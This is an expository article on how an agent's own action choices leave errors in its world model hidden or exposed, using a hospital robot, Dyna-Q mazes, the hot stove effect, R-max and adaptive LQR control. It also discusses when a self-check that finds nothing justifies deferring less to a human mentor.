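# How an agent's own action choices hide or expose errors in its world model

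## What an agent can learn about its model from its own actions

An AI agent makes observations, picks actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Many agents have a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will get after each action. Engineers build agents this way so that the agent can plan by comparing the likely results of several actions before choosing one. But the model learns from past data and has errors. An agent that could find those errors itself could hand control to a person before the errors did any harm. Whether it can find them depends heavily on its own behaviour, because its actions determine which predictions get tested.

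The term "world model" is used loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists uses ranging from learned simulators to systems that generate future observations and actions together. The survey *World Models* (2026) gives a narrower definition that suits an agent checking itself: a learned function that takes the current state and an action and returns a predicted next state and reward. Such a function isn't expected to simulate the world perfectly, but it causes problems when it is accurate enough to act on in some situations and badly wrong in others.

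### The robot and the fire door

A hypothetical delivery robot carries samples from a hospital's wards to its laboratory by one of two corridors. The west corridor is shorter, but it has a fire door that the robot cannot open. The door is actually open half the time, while the robot's world model puts the chance at one in ten. The east corridor is always passable, so the robot goes east on every trip.

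A policy is the rule by which an agent picks actions from what it has seen so far. Zhu defines it formally as a function from the task and the history of observations and actions to a probability for each possible action. The robot's policy is to go east at the junction with probability one. Coverage is how often the data contain each combination of situation and action. The robot's data contain many cases of going east at the junction and none of going west, so the robot learns nothing about what lies down the west corridor, even though it stands at the entrance many times a day.

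The mistake about the fire door is a hidden error, meaning that data gathered under the current policy cannot reveal it, however long the robot runs. If the model also had the wrong length for the east corridor, that would be an exposed error, because the arrival times logged on the first day would differ from the model's predictions.

A learner often weighs several candidate models, and is misspecified when none of them matches the true environment. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give an example with a fair coin. The learner considers only four possible chances of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. It reweights these by Bayes' rule as it sees more flips, and eventually becomes certain of 0.6. So an agent can be certain of a wrong model, because its certainty shows only that no other candidate it considered fits better.

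A self-check is any test an agent runs on its own model, using its own data or predictions. A hospital robot, for instance, might compare its predicted arrival times with the actual ones. A trigger is a rule that hands control to a mentor or a safe fallback when a self-check crosses a threshold. The mentor is a human or trusted policy that can choose an action in the agent's place. Deferral means letting the mentor choose at a given step. The hospital might have the robot call a porter whenever its predicted arrival times have been off by more than a minute for a week. Nobody then has to watch the robot all day, but the robot calls the porter only for errors that the self-check can detect.

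### Why untried actions leave the odds alone

Statisticians score a model by its likelihood, the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. For an agent, the likelihood is the product, over all steps, of the probability that the model gave to the next observation, given the agent's situation and the action it took. Actions that the agent did not take contribute no factors to this product. To compare two models, a Bayesian learner multiplies the odds it started with (the prior odds) by the ratio of the two likelihoods to get the posterior odds.

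Suppose the robot has two candidate models that differ only in the chance that the fire door is open. One puts it at 10 per cent and the other at 50. Both models assign the same probability to everything the robot observes on its trips east, so after a thousand such trips the likelihood ratio is one and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. More trips east will not change them.

The robot's steady preference for east is not itself evidence about west. Balsubramani (2026) points out in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* that a policy picks its actions with the same probabilities under both models, so those probabilities cancel from the ratio. The policy matters only because it determines which factors appear in the ratio.

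Murjani and Patel (2026) proved the general result in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* and checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics mechanically. If two models give the same likelihood to every history that a policy can produce, their posterior odds stay equal to their prior odds, however much data the policy collects. They also ran the calculation on four small simulated environments, with ten random seeds each. In every run, data from the original policy gave exactly zero evidence for one model over the other.

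In their motivating case, a freight planner avoids a shipping lane for one period after each late delivery on it, in the belief that lateness carries over into the next period. Its records contain many shipments on the lane, including many late ones, but the planner cannot tell from them whether the belief is true, because it never uses the lane in the period right after a late delivery. Sending one shipment in that period would test the belief.

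Murjani and Patel show that an agent can visit every state of a model without learning whether the model is true. In their example, the agent can either wait or run down a corridor. Under one model, the far end of the corridor shows a cue that the agent saw at the start, and under the other it shows the result of a coin flip. An agent that always waits passes through every internal state of the first model, including the states that record which cue came up, but never finds out which model is true. In general, two models are indistinguishable under a policy if and only if the policy has zero probability of reaching a point where the models' predictions for some action differ and then taking that action.

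The same gap appears when engineers train a predictor on logs of someone else's behaviour. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) warns that such a predictor does not necessarily model what actions cause. Reading it that way requires both "sufficient action support", meaning coverage, and a sound causal argument. Duan, Savas and colleagues (2021), in *On the Detection of Markov Decision Processes*, instead start with two candidate models and give an algorithm that either finds a policy that will eventually distinguish them or establishes that no such policy exists.

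### How fast the evidence comes in

Most errors are not hidden as completely as the robot's, because an agent sometimes departs from its usual actions or ends up somewhere unusual by chance. It then matters how quickly evidence of the error builds up.

Suppose the robot goes west once. An open door has probability 0.5 under the true model and 0.1 under the wrong one, so finding it open multiplies the odds in favour of the true model by 5. A shut door has probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, so finding it shut multiplies those odds by 5/9. Each happens half the time. Because these factors multiply over repeated trips, we average their logarithms. The average is half of ln 5 plus half of ln(5/9), or about 0.51.

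That average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of outcomes and the predicted one. It is how much a single observation shifts the log-odds towards the truth, on average, when the observations come from the true distribution. Its unit here is the nat, and a shift of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and small when they are close. It grows without limit as the model's probability for something that really happens approaches zero.

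Balsubramani's starting point is an identity: the total expected evidence equals the expected number of visits to each option times the divergence per visit, added up over all the options. It holds even for an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns, and it carries over to combinations of situation and action. Dividing by the number of steps gives the rate:

evidence per step = Σ d(s, a) × KL( true outcomes after s, a ‖ predicted outcomes after s, a )

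The sum is over every situation s and action a, and d(s, a) is the fraction of steps on which an agent following the policy is in situation s and takes action a.

An error of 0.5 nats per visit is roughly the size of the robot's mistake about the door. Starting from even odds, the robot needs ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to reach 100 to 1 against the wrong model, which takes about 9 visits. If the policy makes such a visit once in 1,000 steps, that takes about 9,200 steps, or some fifteen months for a robot that makes 20 trips a day, if each trip is one step. If the policy never makes the visit, d(s, a) is zero, so the term vanishes and the robot never finds the error. The table adds a milder error of 0.02 nats, about the difference between the fair coin and the learner's favourite model of 0.6.

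| How often the policy makes the visit | Steps to 100 to 1, error of 0.5 nats | Steps to 100 to 1, error of 0.02 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 9 | 230 |
| 1 step in 100 | 920 | 23,000 |
| 1 step in 1,000 | 9,200 | 230,000 |
| Never | Never | Never |

These are averages, and individual runs vary. Suppose the robot tries the west corridor three times in its first week and finds the door shut each time, which happens to one robot in eight. The odds now favour the wrong model by about six to one. If the robot takes only the east corridor from then on, those odds never change. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium.

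Errors that appear only after a long run of particular actions are even harder to detect. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) describes two models that differ only if the agent picks "hold" at every step before the last. In that case, a final coin comes up heads a quarter of the time in one model and three quarters of the time in the other. A full run of holds provides 0.55 nats of evidence, about as much as a trip to the fire door, but the probability that the logging policy produces one shrinks by a third with each extra step. By the paper's formula, reaching odds of 100 to 1 between the models takes about 650 episodes when an episode has ten steps, about 37,000 when it has twenty, and over two million when it has thirty.

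An agent can also gather less evidence about its model as it gets better at its task. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) covers learners that do well in every environment of some class. After T steps, such a learner must have gathered at least about ln T nats of evidence against any rival model under which different behaviour would be best. That is 14 nats after a million steps and 21 after a billion. To gather much more about its neglected options, it would have to spend more time away from its best actions and lose reward. A less skilled agent that made our 0.5-nat visit once every thousand steps would have 500 nats after a million steps.

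### Checks that lack the true model

All of these figures overstate how well the self-check would work in practice, because they assume it has the true model to compare with. A real agent has only its own model, a record of what happened, and perhaps a few alternative models that someone included.

Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, studied tests that watch a stream of states and raise an alarm when no model in a given set could plausibly have produced it. Here too, the wait for an alarm depends on the visit-weighted divergence. If a test may raise false alarms at most 1 per cent of the time, its average wait is at least ln 100 divided by that divergence, minus a correction that does not depend on the false-alarm rate. Their own test has to estimate the true behaviour from counts, so it needs a higher threshold and takes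 longer. With five states that have each come up 200 times, their formula puts the threshold at about 103 nats, compared with 4.6 if the true behaviour is known. They think the threshold may be stricter than necessary, since they saw no false alarms in their trials. The extra wait also shrinks towards zero as a share of the total as the permitted false-alarm rate goes to zero, but that is little help to a hospital that wants an answer this month.

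The test does work when the data are good. Sethi and colleagues used it to check whether simple linear models could describe the motion of the car in Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. The evidence against those models rose steadily, and fastest against the crudest. But the car was taking actions uniformly at random, which gives broad coverage. The test statistic adds up evidence only over states the agent has visited, so better statistics would not have helped the robot with the fire door.

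### Three readings of a silent check

If an agent's self-check finds no error in its model, there are three possible explanations. The model may be right, it may have an error too small or too rare to have shown up yet, or it may be wrong about something the agent has never tried.

The right response depends on why no error has appeared. If the model is right, the hospital can leave the robot alone. If an error is slow to show, more steps will reveal it, and the formula gives a rough estimate of how many. For the earlier example of a 0.5-nat error that comes up once in 1,000 steps, the expected evidence after 1,000 steps is only half a nat, so seeing no sign of the error by then means almost nothing. After 100,000 steps the expected evidence is 50 nats, and still seeing no sign of it is strong evidence that no such error exists. If the robot's actions never test the faulty part of the model,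 repeating them won't reveal the error, and finding it requires a different action or data from someone who took one.

Murjani and Patel note that, within a single run, an agent cannot distinguish odds that will never move from odds that are moving slowly. The robot can still count how often it has tried each action. Its log shows that it has never gone west, so it should not treat the absence of errors there as support for its model's predictions. But an agent that groups its experience too coarsely will overestimate how much it has covered. The freight planner's log, for example, looks complete until someone sorts the shipments by what happened just before them.

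Whether a self-check that finds no errors justifies leaving a human out of the loop therefore depends on how the agent picks its actions. One agent stays in familiar situations because its model predicts that all others are risky. Another copies a mentor, and a third searches for the plan with the best predicted outcome and carries it out. All three could run the same self-check with the same threshold and find no errors. Depending on the agent, that result could mean that the model is right, that evidence of an error has not arrived yet, or that the agent never took the actions that would test the model.

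## A maze that gets harder and a maze that gets easier

When an agent acts on a flawed world model, its actions expose some of the model's errors and keep others hidden. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes two maze experiments that show one case of each. He ran them to test Dyna, his design for an agent that acts, learns a world model and plans with that model all at once. In one maze the agent's usual path closes, and in the other a better path opens.

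Both mazes are small grids with a start, a goal and some barriers. The agent can step up, down, left or right, but stays where it is if a barrier or the edge blocks the step. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the start. Every other step gives 0, so an agent that takes a shorter path collects reward faster.

### How Dyna-Q learns and plans

Dyna-Q, the version of Dyna that matters here, keeps two tables. The first holds a value for each combination of square and action, which estimates the future reward from taking that action there and acting well afterwards. Later rewards count for less. The second table is the world model. For each combination the agent has tried, it holds the reward and the next square that followed last time. The agent then repeats four steps:

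1. It takes the action with the highest value in its current square. Many versions also pick a random action now and then.
2. It observes the reward and the next square, and updates the value of the action it took.
3. It writes the reward and the next square into the model, over any earlier entry.
4. It draws old combinations from the model at random and updates their values too, as if the recorded results had just happened again. Sutton's agents did this ten times for every real step.

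The update is the same for real and replayed steps:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in square s, r is the reward, s′ is the next square, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The step size α sets how far each update moves the value, and γ, slightly below one, discounts later rewards.

The fourth step, planning, uses replay to spread values back along the route while the agent is still walking. Without planning, the first arrival at the goal changes only the value of the last move, and the second extends the change back one more square.

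### The closed path and the shortcut

In the blocking maze, a short path initially led round the right-hand end of a barrier. After 1,000 steps, Sutton closed it and opened a longer path round the left-hand end. The agent followed its usual route, tried to step through the closed gap and stayed where it was. That one failed step contradicted the model, so the agent overwrote the model's entry for it. Replay then lowered the values along the old route. Dyna-Q took about 800 steps to find the new path, averaged over 50 runs. It spent much of that time wandering behind the barrier because it had learned that the old path was closed but not where the new one was.

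Another agent in the same experiment, Dyna-AHC, earned almost no reward after the path closed. It also updated its model after every real step, but it chose actions from a separate table of tendencies. An agent can therefore have evidence that its model is wrong and still not recover.

The shortcut maze starts with only a long path, around the left-hand end. After 3,000 steps, Sutton opened a shorter path on the right without closing the long one. Dyna-Q never switched. Its model still had a wall where the shortcut now was, so replaying old entries reinforced its preference for the long path. More planning made the agent less likely to explore the right side and discover the shortcut.

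Occasional random steps do little to help an agent find the shortcut. Suppose the agent moves at random one step in ten, and the shortcut lies five squares off its usual route. All five steps have to be random and in the right direction, since otherwise the agent turns back. With four directions, the chance is 0.025 for each step, so the chance of all five on any one attempt is 0.025 to the fifth power, or about one in 100 million.

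A self-check that compares each predicted square with the actual one would find an error the first time the agent hit the barrier in the blocking maze. It would find no error in the shortcut maze, because every prediction about the long path is still correct. If the agent called a mentor only when this check found an error, it would call one when the maze got harder but never when it got easier.

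Sutton's remedy was Dyna-Q+, which adds a bonus for neglected actions. It counts the steps τ since the agent last tried each action in each square, and during replay it adds κ√τ to the recorded reward, where κ is a small constant. If κ is 0.001, an action last tried 100 steps ago gets a bonus of 0.01, and one last tried 10,000 steps ago gets 0.1. Replay passes the bonus back from square to square, so a neglected corner can raise the values of all the squares on the way to it. The agent then plans a whole trip there, without needing five lucky steps in a row. Dyna-Q+ can also replay actions the agent has never tried, initially assuming that they give no reward and leave the agent where it is.

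Only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. It also learned the original route faster than the other agents in both mazes. But it kept making detours to recheck old walls, and by the time the shortcut opened it was earning reward at a slightly lower rate than plain Dyna-Q. In a maze that never changes, it would eventually fall behind plain Dyna-Q. Sutton suggested adding a learning process that adjusts the size of the bonus to how often the environment changes. But an agent that rarely rechecks old walls would give this process little evidence of when they are removed.

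### Which errors the agent corrects

The same asymmetry appears with just two actions. Action A gives a reward of 5, which the model predicts correctly, but the model may be wrong about action B. The agent always takes the action with the higher predicted reward, then replaces that prediction with the reward it received.

| True reward of B | Predicted reward of B | What the agent does | What becomes of the error |
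|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | Tries B once, then takes A | The agent corrects it, at a cost of 2 |
| 8 | 3 | Always takes A | It stays, and costs 3 on every step |
| 3 | 4 | Always takes A | It stays, and costs nothing |
| 8 | 6 | Always takes B | The agent corrects it at no cost |

If the model predicts a reward of 8 for B but B gives only 3, the agent chooses B and discovers the error, as in the blocking maze. If the model predicts 3 and B would give 8, the agent avoids B and the error stays hidden, as in the shortcut maze. In this second case, every prediction the agent checks is exactly right, yet it misses out on 3,000 units of reward over 1,000 steps.

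The direction of the error matters because it affects which action looks best. If the agent overestimates B but still ranks it below A, it won't notice that error either, but the error does no harm while A's reward stays at 5. If A's reward dropped to 3.5, the agent would switch to B and discover the mistake.

Agents in noisy environments adjust their predictions gradually, so they leave part of an overestimate uncorrected. Suppose the agent predicts 8 for B, whose true value is 3, and each try moves the prediction a tenth of the remaining distance towards 3. After nine tries the prediction is 4.94, just below A's 5, so the agent stops taking B and never corrects the rest of the error.

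A bonus like the one in Dyna-Q+ would lead the agent that underestimates B to correct its error. With κ at 0.1, the bonus makes up the gap of 2 between the two predictions after roughly 400 steps. The agent then tries B, receives 8 and switches for good. If B's reward really were only 3, the agent would lose 2 every 400 steps or so, which is 0.005 per step. That loss is small compared with a possible gain of 3 per step, but a real agent has thousands of actions to recheck, and it may lose far more than 2 by trying some of them.

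### The hot stove effect

In the shortcut maze, the agent's prediction was too low because the maze changed after the agent had learned it. Bad luck can also make a prediction too low in a world that doesn't change, as when the hospital robot finds the fire door shut on its first three tries and never goes back. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

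They argue that a learner who repeats what went well becomes biased against options that look worse at first than they are. The bias is mainly against risky and novel options, so a person or a company can seem averse to risk or change just because of how it learns. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but the learner then takes longer to drop options that really are bad.

A learner can underestimate an option without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise only one more, then averages all the draws. The true mean is 0, but the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of such learners end up below zero. This happens because the later draws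 dilute a good start much more than a bad one. A first average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 in expectation after ten more draws, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67 after one more. If the learner stops drawing after a bad start, the same calculation gives an expected final average of −0.235.

Bayesian updating removes only part of the problem. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners' beliefs are right on average across all learners. But if learners sample more after good results, and payoffs and prior beliefs are both normally distributed, most learners still end up with a belief below that average, while a minority with high beliefs makes up the difference.

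People also find it harder to notice an improvement than a decline. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022) had participants choose 100 times between a safe button worth 250 points and a risky one worth either 500 or nothing. For one group the chance of winning 500 rose from 1 per cent to 100 per cent over the session, and for another it fell from 100 per cent to 1, so the better button changed halfway through. Among participants who saw only the result of the button they pressed, those with the worsening option picked the better button 67 per cent of the time in the second half, compared with 44 per cent for those with the improving option.

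Other participants also saw what the unchosen button would have paid, so they had the information whose absence causes the hot stove effect. The gap shrank but remained, at 64 per cent against 52. Konstantinidis and colleagues conclude that the hot stove effect is only part of the explanation. In their models of memory and learning, the people who adapted best in either direction gave more weight to recent results. So an agent that receives data on untried actions may still learn from that data too slowly.

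### Optimism as a self-test

An agent that corrects its overestimates but keeps its underestimates does better with a model that overestimates. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) presents an algorithm based on this idea. The model initially assigns the highest possible reward to every action in every state, and predicts that every action leads to an imaginary state where that reward continues forever. The agent computes the best plan under this model and follows it. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces the optimistic entry with the frequencies it has observed.

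The reason this works is a chain of two inequalities:

predicted value of the plan ≥ value of the best possible policy ≥ value the plan actually earns

Because the model is optimistic, the value it predicts for its plan is at least as high as the value of the best policy, and no plan can earn more than the best policy. If the plan earns what the model predicted, all three values are equal and the plan is already a best policy. If it earns less, the model was too optimistic about something the agent did along the way, and the agent now has data on it.

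When Dyna-Q's predictions come true in the shortcut maze, they support its model only along the path it took. An optimistic agent learns more from earning as much as its model predicted, because the result is also evidence that no untried path is better. Its model may still be wrong about those paths, but they cannot beat its current plan.

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with high probability, R-max gets close to the best average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But the proof sets a very high threshold for trying an action "often enough". For 50 states, plans of 20 steps, a maximum reward of 1 and an error tolerance of 0.1, the threshold is about 64 trillion tries of each action in each state, although one try is enough in a maze where an action always has the same result.

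*The many faces of optimism* (2008) reaches a similar guarantee with an optimistic starting model, and how optimistic that model is controls how much the agent explores. OLIVE, a later algorithm for problems with too many states to list, starts with a set of candidate value predictions. It runs the policy of the candidate that predicts the highest return and compares that prediction with the actual return. If the actual return is lower, OLIVE discards candidates that do not fit the data.

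R-max is optimistic only about unfamiliar actions. Once it has learned that a wall is there, it stops checking, so it would miss Sutton's shortcut just as Dyna-Q did. The bonus in Dyna-Q+ keeps growing the longer an action goes untried, so the method still works after the maze changes. Both R-max and Dyna-Q+ make the agent try actions merely because they might lead to high reward, which is a poor approach where a mistake is irreversible.

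### High values for places that do not exist

The imaginary state in R-max does no lasting harm, because when the agent tries an action, it replaces the entry that led there. If the false entry remains after the agent tries the action, acting optimistically no longer corrects the error. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024) studied Dyna agents with this problem in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*.

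Dyna-Q replays only transitions that the agent has experienced. A neural network used as a model can also generate states that the agent can never reach, which matters even more for planners that search the model for the best predicted outcome. Real experience never directly updates the value of an unreachable state, so that value depends on how the engineers initialised it and how the network generalises. Aminmansour and colleagues call such values hallucinated, and they also apply the term to states that the agent visits too rarely to learn their values. Their Hallucinated Value Hypothesis is that planning does damage when it moves the values of real states towards the values of simulated ones.

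To test this, they built BorderWorld, a 42-by-42 grid with a goal in the centre and a border of squares that the agent cannot enter. The agents' model was correct except that, in it, a step outwards from the edge led into the border. All values started at 1, the same as the reward for reaching the goal. When an agent actually steps outwards, it stays where it is, and the resulting update lowers the value of the move. Replaying the same step through the flawed model raises the value again.

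Five planners each ran for 250,000 steps, with results averaged over 30 runs. Three updated the values of real squares towards those of simulated ones. Their reward rose a little at first and then levelled off. After 100,000 steps they had high values all along the edge, where there was no reward, and they headed there instead of to the goal. The other two ran the model backwards from a square the agent had visited to generate squares it might have come from, then updated the values of those squares towards the value of the real one. Neither picked up false values along the edge, and both earned far more reward.

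In BorderWorld, an agent that checked its predicted positions against its actual ones would have detected errors, because the model was wrong every time the agent bumped into the edge. The agent could not detect the error in the value of the border squares, because it could never stand on one and see what followed. The researchers had deliberately put the flaw in the model and kept the model fixed. They acknowledge that in a world this simple, an agent that kept training its model might eventually repair it, since its plans take it to where the model is wrong.

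They then tried three standard tasks using neural networks trained on 100,000 samples, with no deliberate flaw. In Catcher and Puddleworld, the three planners that updated towards simulated states did worse than Q-learning, which is roughly Dyna-Q without the model, so planning hurt their performance. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, two of these three planners beat Q-learning.

This evidence is less direct than BorderWorld's, because the researchers measured reward and could not easily count hallucinated values. Other things also affected the results. One of the two planners that had avoided the problem in BorderWorld did worse than Q-learning in Puddleworld, probably because it spread values back too slowly.

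Retraining the models every 32 steps helped some planners and hurt others. The planner that ran backwards over several steps still did best in Catcher and Puddleworld, while the differences in Cartpole were smaller. Aminmansour and colleagues suggest that a network may become more accurate in one region but less accurate in another, where it starts to generate new false states. They add that retraining can correct a hallucinated value only if the value is high enough to attract the agent. If it is too low, the agent avoids the actions that lead there, and the network never gets the data needed to correct the mistake.

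## A controller whose steady feedback conceals what it has wrong

Dyna-Q missed the shortcut because it never went there. An agent can also be unable to correct its model even though it acts on the system at every step, with inputs of every size. The standard example is a controller that holds a level, a temperature or a speed near a target. Many such controllers measure how far the system is from the target and push back in proportion, and the fixed proportion hides the error in the model.

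Take a controller that keeps the water in a tank at a set level. Let x be the distance of the level from its target, and let u be the controller's input, which adds water when positive and drains it when negative. The level then follows the simplest equation in control theory:

next x = a·x + b·u + noise

Here a is the share of a deviation that remains one step later if the controller does nothing, and b is how far one unit of input moves the level. The controller sets u = K·x, where the number K is its gain. Substituting this into the equation gives

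next x = (a + bK)·x + noise

However long the tank runs with a fixed gain K, its records depend on a and b only through the sum a + bK. Engineers say that a and b are then not identifiable in closed loop, which means that data from the system running with its controller attached cannot determine either one.

Suppose the true values are a = 1 and b = 0.5, but the controller's model has a = 0.8 and b = 0.3. In the model, a fifth of any deviation disappears by itself and the valve is weaker than it really is. With K = −1, the two mistakes cancel. The true coefficient is 1 − 0.5 and the model's is 0.8 − 0.3, so half of each deviation remains after one step in both cases. The controller therefore cannot use these data to distinguish its model from the truth. With K = −2, the true coefficient is 0 and the model's is 0.2. If the noise has variance 1, that difference provides 0.02 nats of evidence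 per step, enough for odds of 100 to 1 against the model after about 230 steps.

The usual way to estimate a and b is least squares, which picks the values with the smallest total squared prediction error. This means fitting a flat surface to points plotted by x, u and the next x. If u always equals −x, the points all lie above or below the line u = −x, and the surface can tilt about that line without fitting any worse. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for the error of the estimate that involves inverting a matrix built from x and u, which has no inverse when u is a fixed multiple of x.

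### Why the controller keeps the wrong gain

Without noise, two different gains would be enough to find the error. K = −1 gives a − b = 0.5 and K = −2 gives a − 2b = 0, so a = 1 and b = 0.5. But the controller has a reason to keep K at −1.

Many learning controllers use certainty equivalence, which *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) defines as designing the controller with the current best estimate in place of the true parameters. The controller uses the gain that would be best if its estimate were exactly right. The best gain is the one that minimizes the average of x² + r·u² per step, where r sets how heavily use of the input is penalized. This is a simple case of the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR).

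With r = 0.25, the best gain for the wrong model is exactly −1. The model correctly predicts the controller's average cost of 1.67 per step with this gain. The best gain for the real tank is about −1.24, which would lower the cost to 1.62. The controller's cost is therefore 3 per cent higher than necessary, yet the data it collects keep confirming the wrong model.

Many other wrong models confirm themselves in the same way. The table gives a few of them for the same tank.

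| a in the model | b in the model | Gain the controller picks | Average cost, predicted and actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 0.5 (true) | −1.24 | 1.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | −1.0 | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.18 | −0.8 | 1.81 |
| 0.78 | 0.07 | −0.5 | 2.43 |

In the last row, the model's valve is so weak that the controller hardly uses it. The cost is 50% higher than necessary but still matches the prediction.

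A real learner's gain changes at first because its early estimates are rough and keep changing. Each new gain adds an equation, but as the gain settles, the data stop providing new information. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) cites Polderman's 1986 result that controllers of this kind generally converge to the best gain only if they identify the true parameters.

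### Invisible errors and harmless ones

Now suppose that there is no penalty on inputs, so r = 0. The best gain is then −a/b, which cancels the whole deviation in a single step. For the wrong model that is −0.8/0.3, or about −2.67. The model predicts that the level will return to its target at the next step, apart from noise. In the real tank the coefficient is 1 − 1.33, or about −0.33, so the level overshoots by a third of the deviation every time. This overshoot exposes the error that stayed hidden when inputs were penalized. It provides about 0.06 nats of evidence against the model per step, so a self-check could reach 100 to 1 in about 75 steps.

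Some errors stay hidden even when there is no penalty on input. A model with a = 0.8 and b = 0.4 gives K = −2, which is also the best gain for the real tank, and it predicts the closed loop correctly. Running this controller never reveals how strong the valve is, but this does no harm because, without a penalty, the best gain depends only on the ratio of a to b. When input is penalized, the best gain also depends on how much effect each unit of input has.

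Vignola and colleagues turned this distinction into a general condition. They call a small change to the true parameters invisible if it leaves the data unchanged while the best controller is running. They call the change harmless if a controller designed for the changed parameters does no worse on the real system, to second order in the size of the change. Controller identifiability holds when every invisible change is harmless. In the tank, it holds if r = 0 and fails if r is positive.

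The idea comes from *Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026), which gives two examples that penalize inputs. In Liu's system, the state has two parts. At each step, the first becomes 0.6 times its current value, plus the input and noise, and the second is pure noise. The best input is −0.3 times the first part. An added term proportional to (0.3 × first part + input) is zero as long as the controller uses that input, so the data can't reveal it.

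If the extra term acts on the second part of the state, it is harmless, because the old input keeps the term at zero and any other input would only disturb that part. If the term acts on the first part, the input has become more effective at something the controller is designed to do, so the best gain changes. Both errors are equally invisible, but correcting the model could improve control only in the second case.

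Whether controller identifiability holds affects how fast regret grows, where regret is the total loss beyond the best controller's. Vignola and colleagues prove that when it holds, certainty equivalence with a short initial experiment has expected regret of order log² T after T steps. They also describe a family of systems, including one where the condition fails, and show that no method can guarantee regret of lower order than √T across the whole family. Ignoring constants, log² T is about 190 after a million steps and √T is 1,000. After a billion steps, they are about 430 and 32,000.

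In that family, the unknown parameter is how strongly the input pushes on one part of the state. When it is zero, the best controller does nothing and so learns nothing about it. When it is slightly positive or negative, the best controllers push in opposite directions, but too gently for the data to show quickly which is right. The result is about long-run growth. With free inputs, the constants in the proof make the guaranteed loss positive only after about 44 million steps.

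An agent generally cannot verify controller identifiability before learning, because the condition depends on the true parameters. Sometimes prior knowledge is enough to establish that the condition holds. Vignola and colleagues simulated a cart that balances a pole, with no cost on inputs. The length of the pole fixes the ratio of the force's effects on the cart and the pole. A controller given this ratio satisfies the condition even if the motor's strength is unknown. Over 700,000 steps and 100 runs, its regret grew at a rate consistent with the log² T bound. A second controller, which had to estimate the two effects separately, accumulated regret visibly faster.

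### Adding noise to the input

The direct remedy is to add a random signal v to the input, so that u = K·x + v. The closed loop becomes

next x = (a + bK)·x + b·v + noise

Because v is unrelated to x, the controller can work out b from how the next level varies with v. It already knows a + bK, so it can then work out a. Control engineers call a signal persistently exciting if it keeps varying enough, in every direction that matters, for the data to determine all the parameters. The formal definition in *Composite Learning Adaptive Control without Excitation Condition* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) requires the accumulated variation in each direction to exceed a fixed minimum over every time window of some fixed length.

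In the tank with r = 0.25 and K = −1, noise of variance 0.25 provides 0.005 nats of evidence per step against the wrong model, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 920 steps. The noise raises the average cost per step from 1.67 to 1.83, which adds about 150 units over the whole test. The better gain then saves 0.05 per step, offsetting the added cost after about another 3,200 steps. Quieter noise wouldn't lower the total, because halving the variance halves the extra cost per step but doubles the number of steps.

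Noise that never faded would keep the loss too high, so engineers usually let it fade. If its variance at step t is 1/√t, both the total loss from the noise and the total evidence grow like √T. The squared error of the estimates then shrinks like 1/√T. The loss per step from a slightly wrong gain is proportional to that squared error, so it also adds up to order √T. Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2018) proved in *Input Perturbations for Adaptive Control and Learning* that certainty equivalence with suitable input noise achieves this rate throughout the run.

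As the noise fades, the self-check becomes less able to find new errors of this kind. After a million steps on that schedule, the noise variance is 0.001. If the tank then changed in a way that cancelled out at the current gain, the self-check could take 230,000 steps to reach 100 to 1.

Adding noise is not always the right choice. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) studies a system with a single state variable in which an opponent, rather than chance, chooses the disturbances. The best policy there only rejects models that contradict the data and changes its current model as little as the data allow, without any probing. One reason is that an opponent whose disturbances are at least as large as the probing signal can cancel it, so a controller that relies on a separate testing phase learns nothing from that phase. Ordinary random noise is not chosen to cancel the probe.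 *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) describes a case with such noise, where a near-optimal controller fails to reveal parameters that matter for control until a probing term is added.

### Bursting

Without added noise, a wrong estimate can drift. Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) describes how a controller that keeps updating its estimates can run quietly for a long time, suddenly produce large swings, and then settle down again.

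Hovd and Bitmead explain the cycle in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*. The estimates first settle on the set of models that fit the data equally well. Noise then moves them along that set, and nothing in the data corrects the drift. Eventually they come close to a model in which the input has almost no effect on some part of the system. The controller responds to this supposed weakness with violent inputs. The resulting swings provide enough information to return the estimates to sensible values, and the drift begins again.

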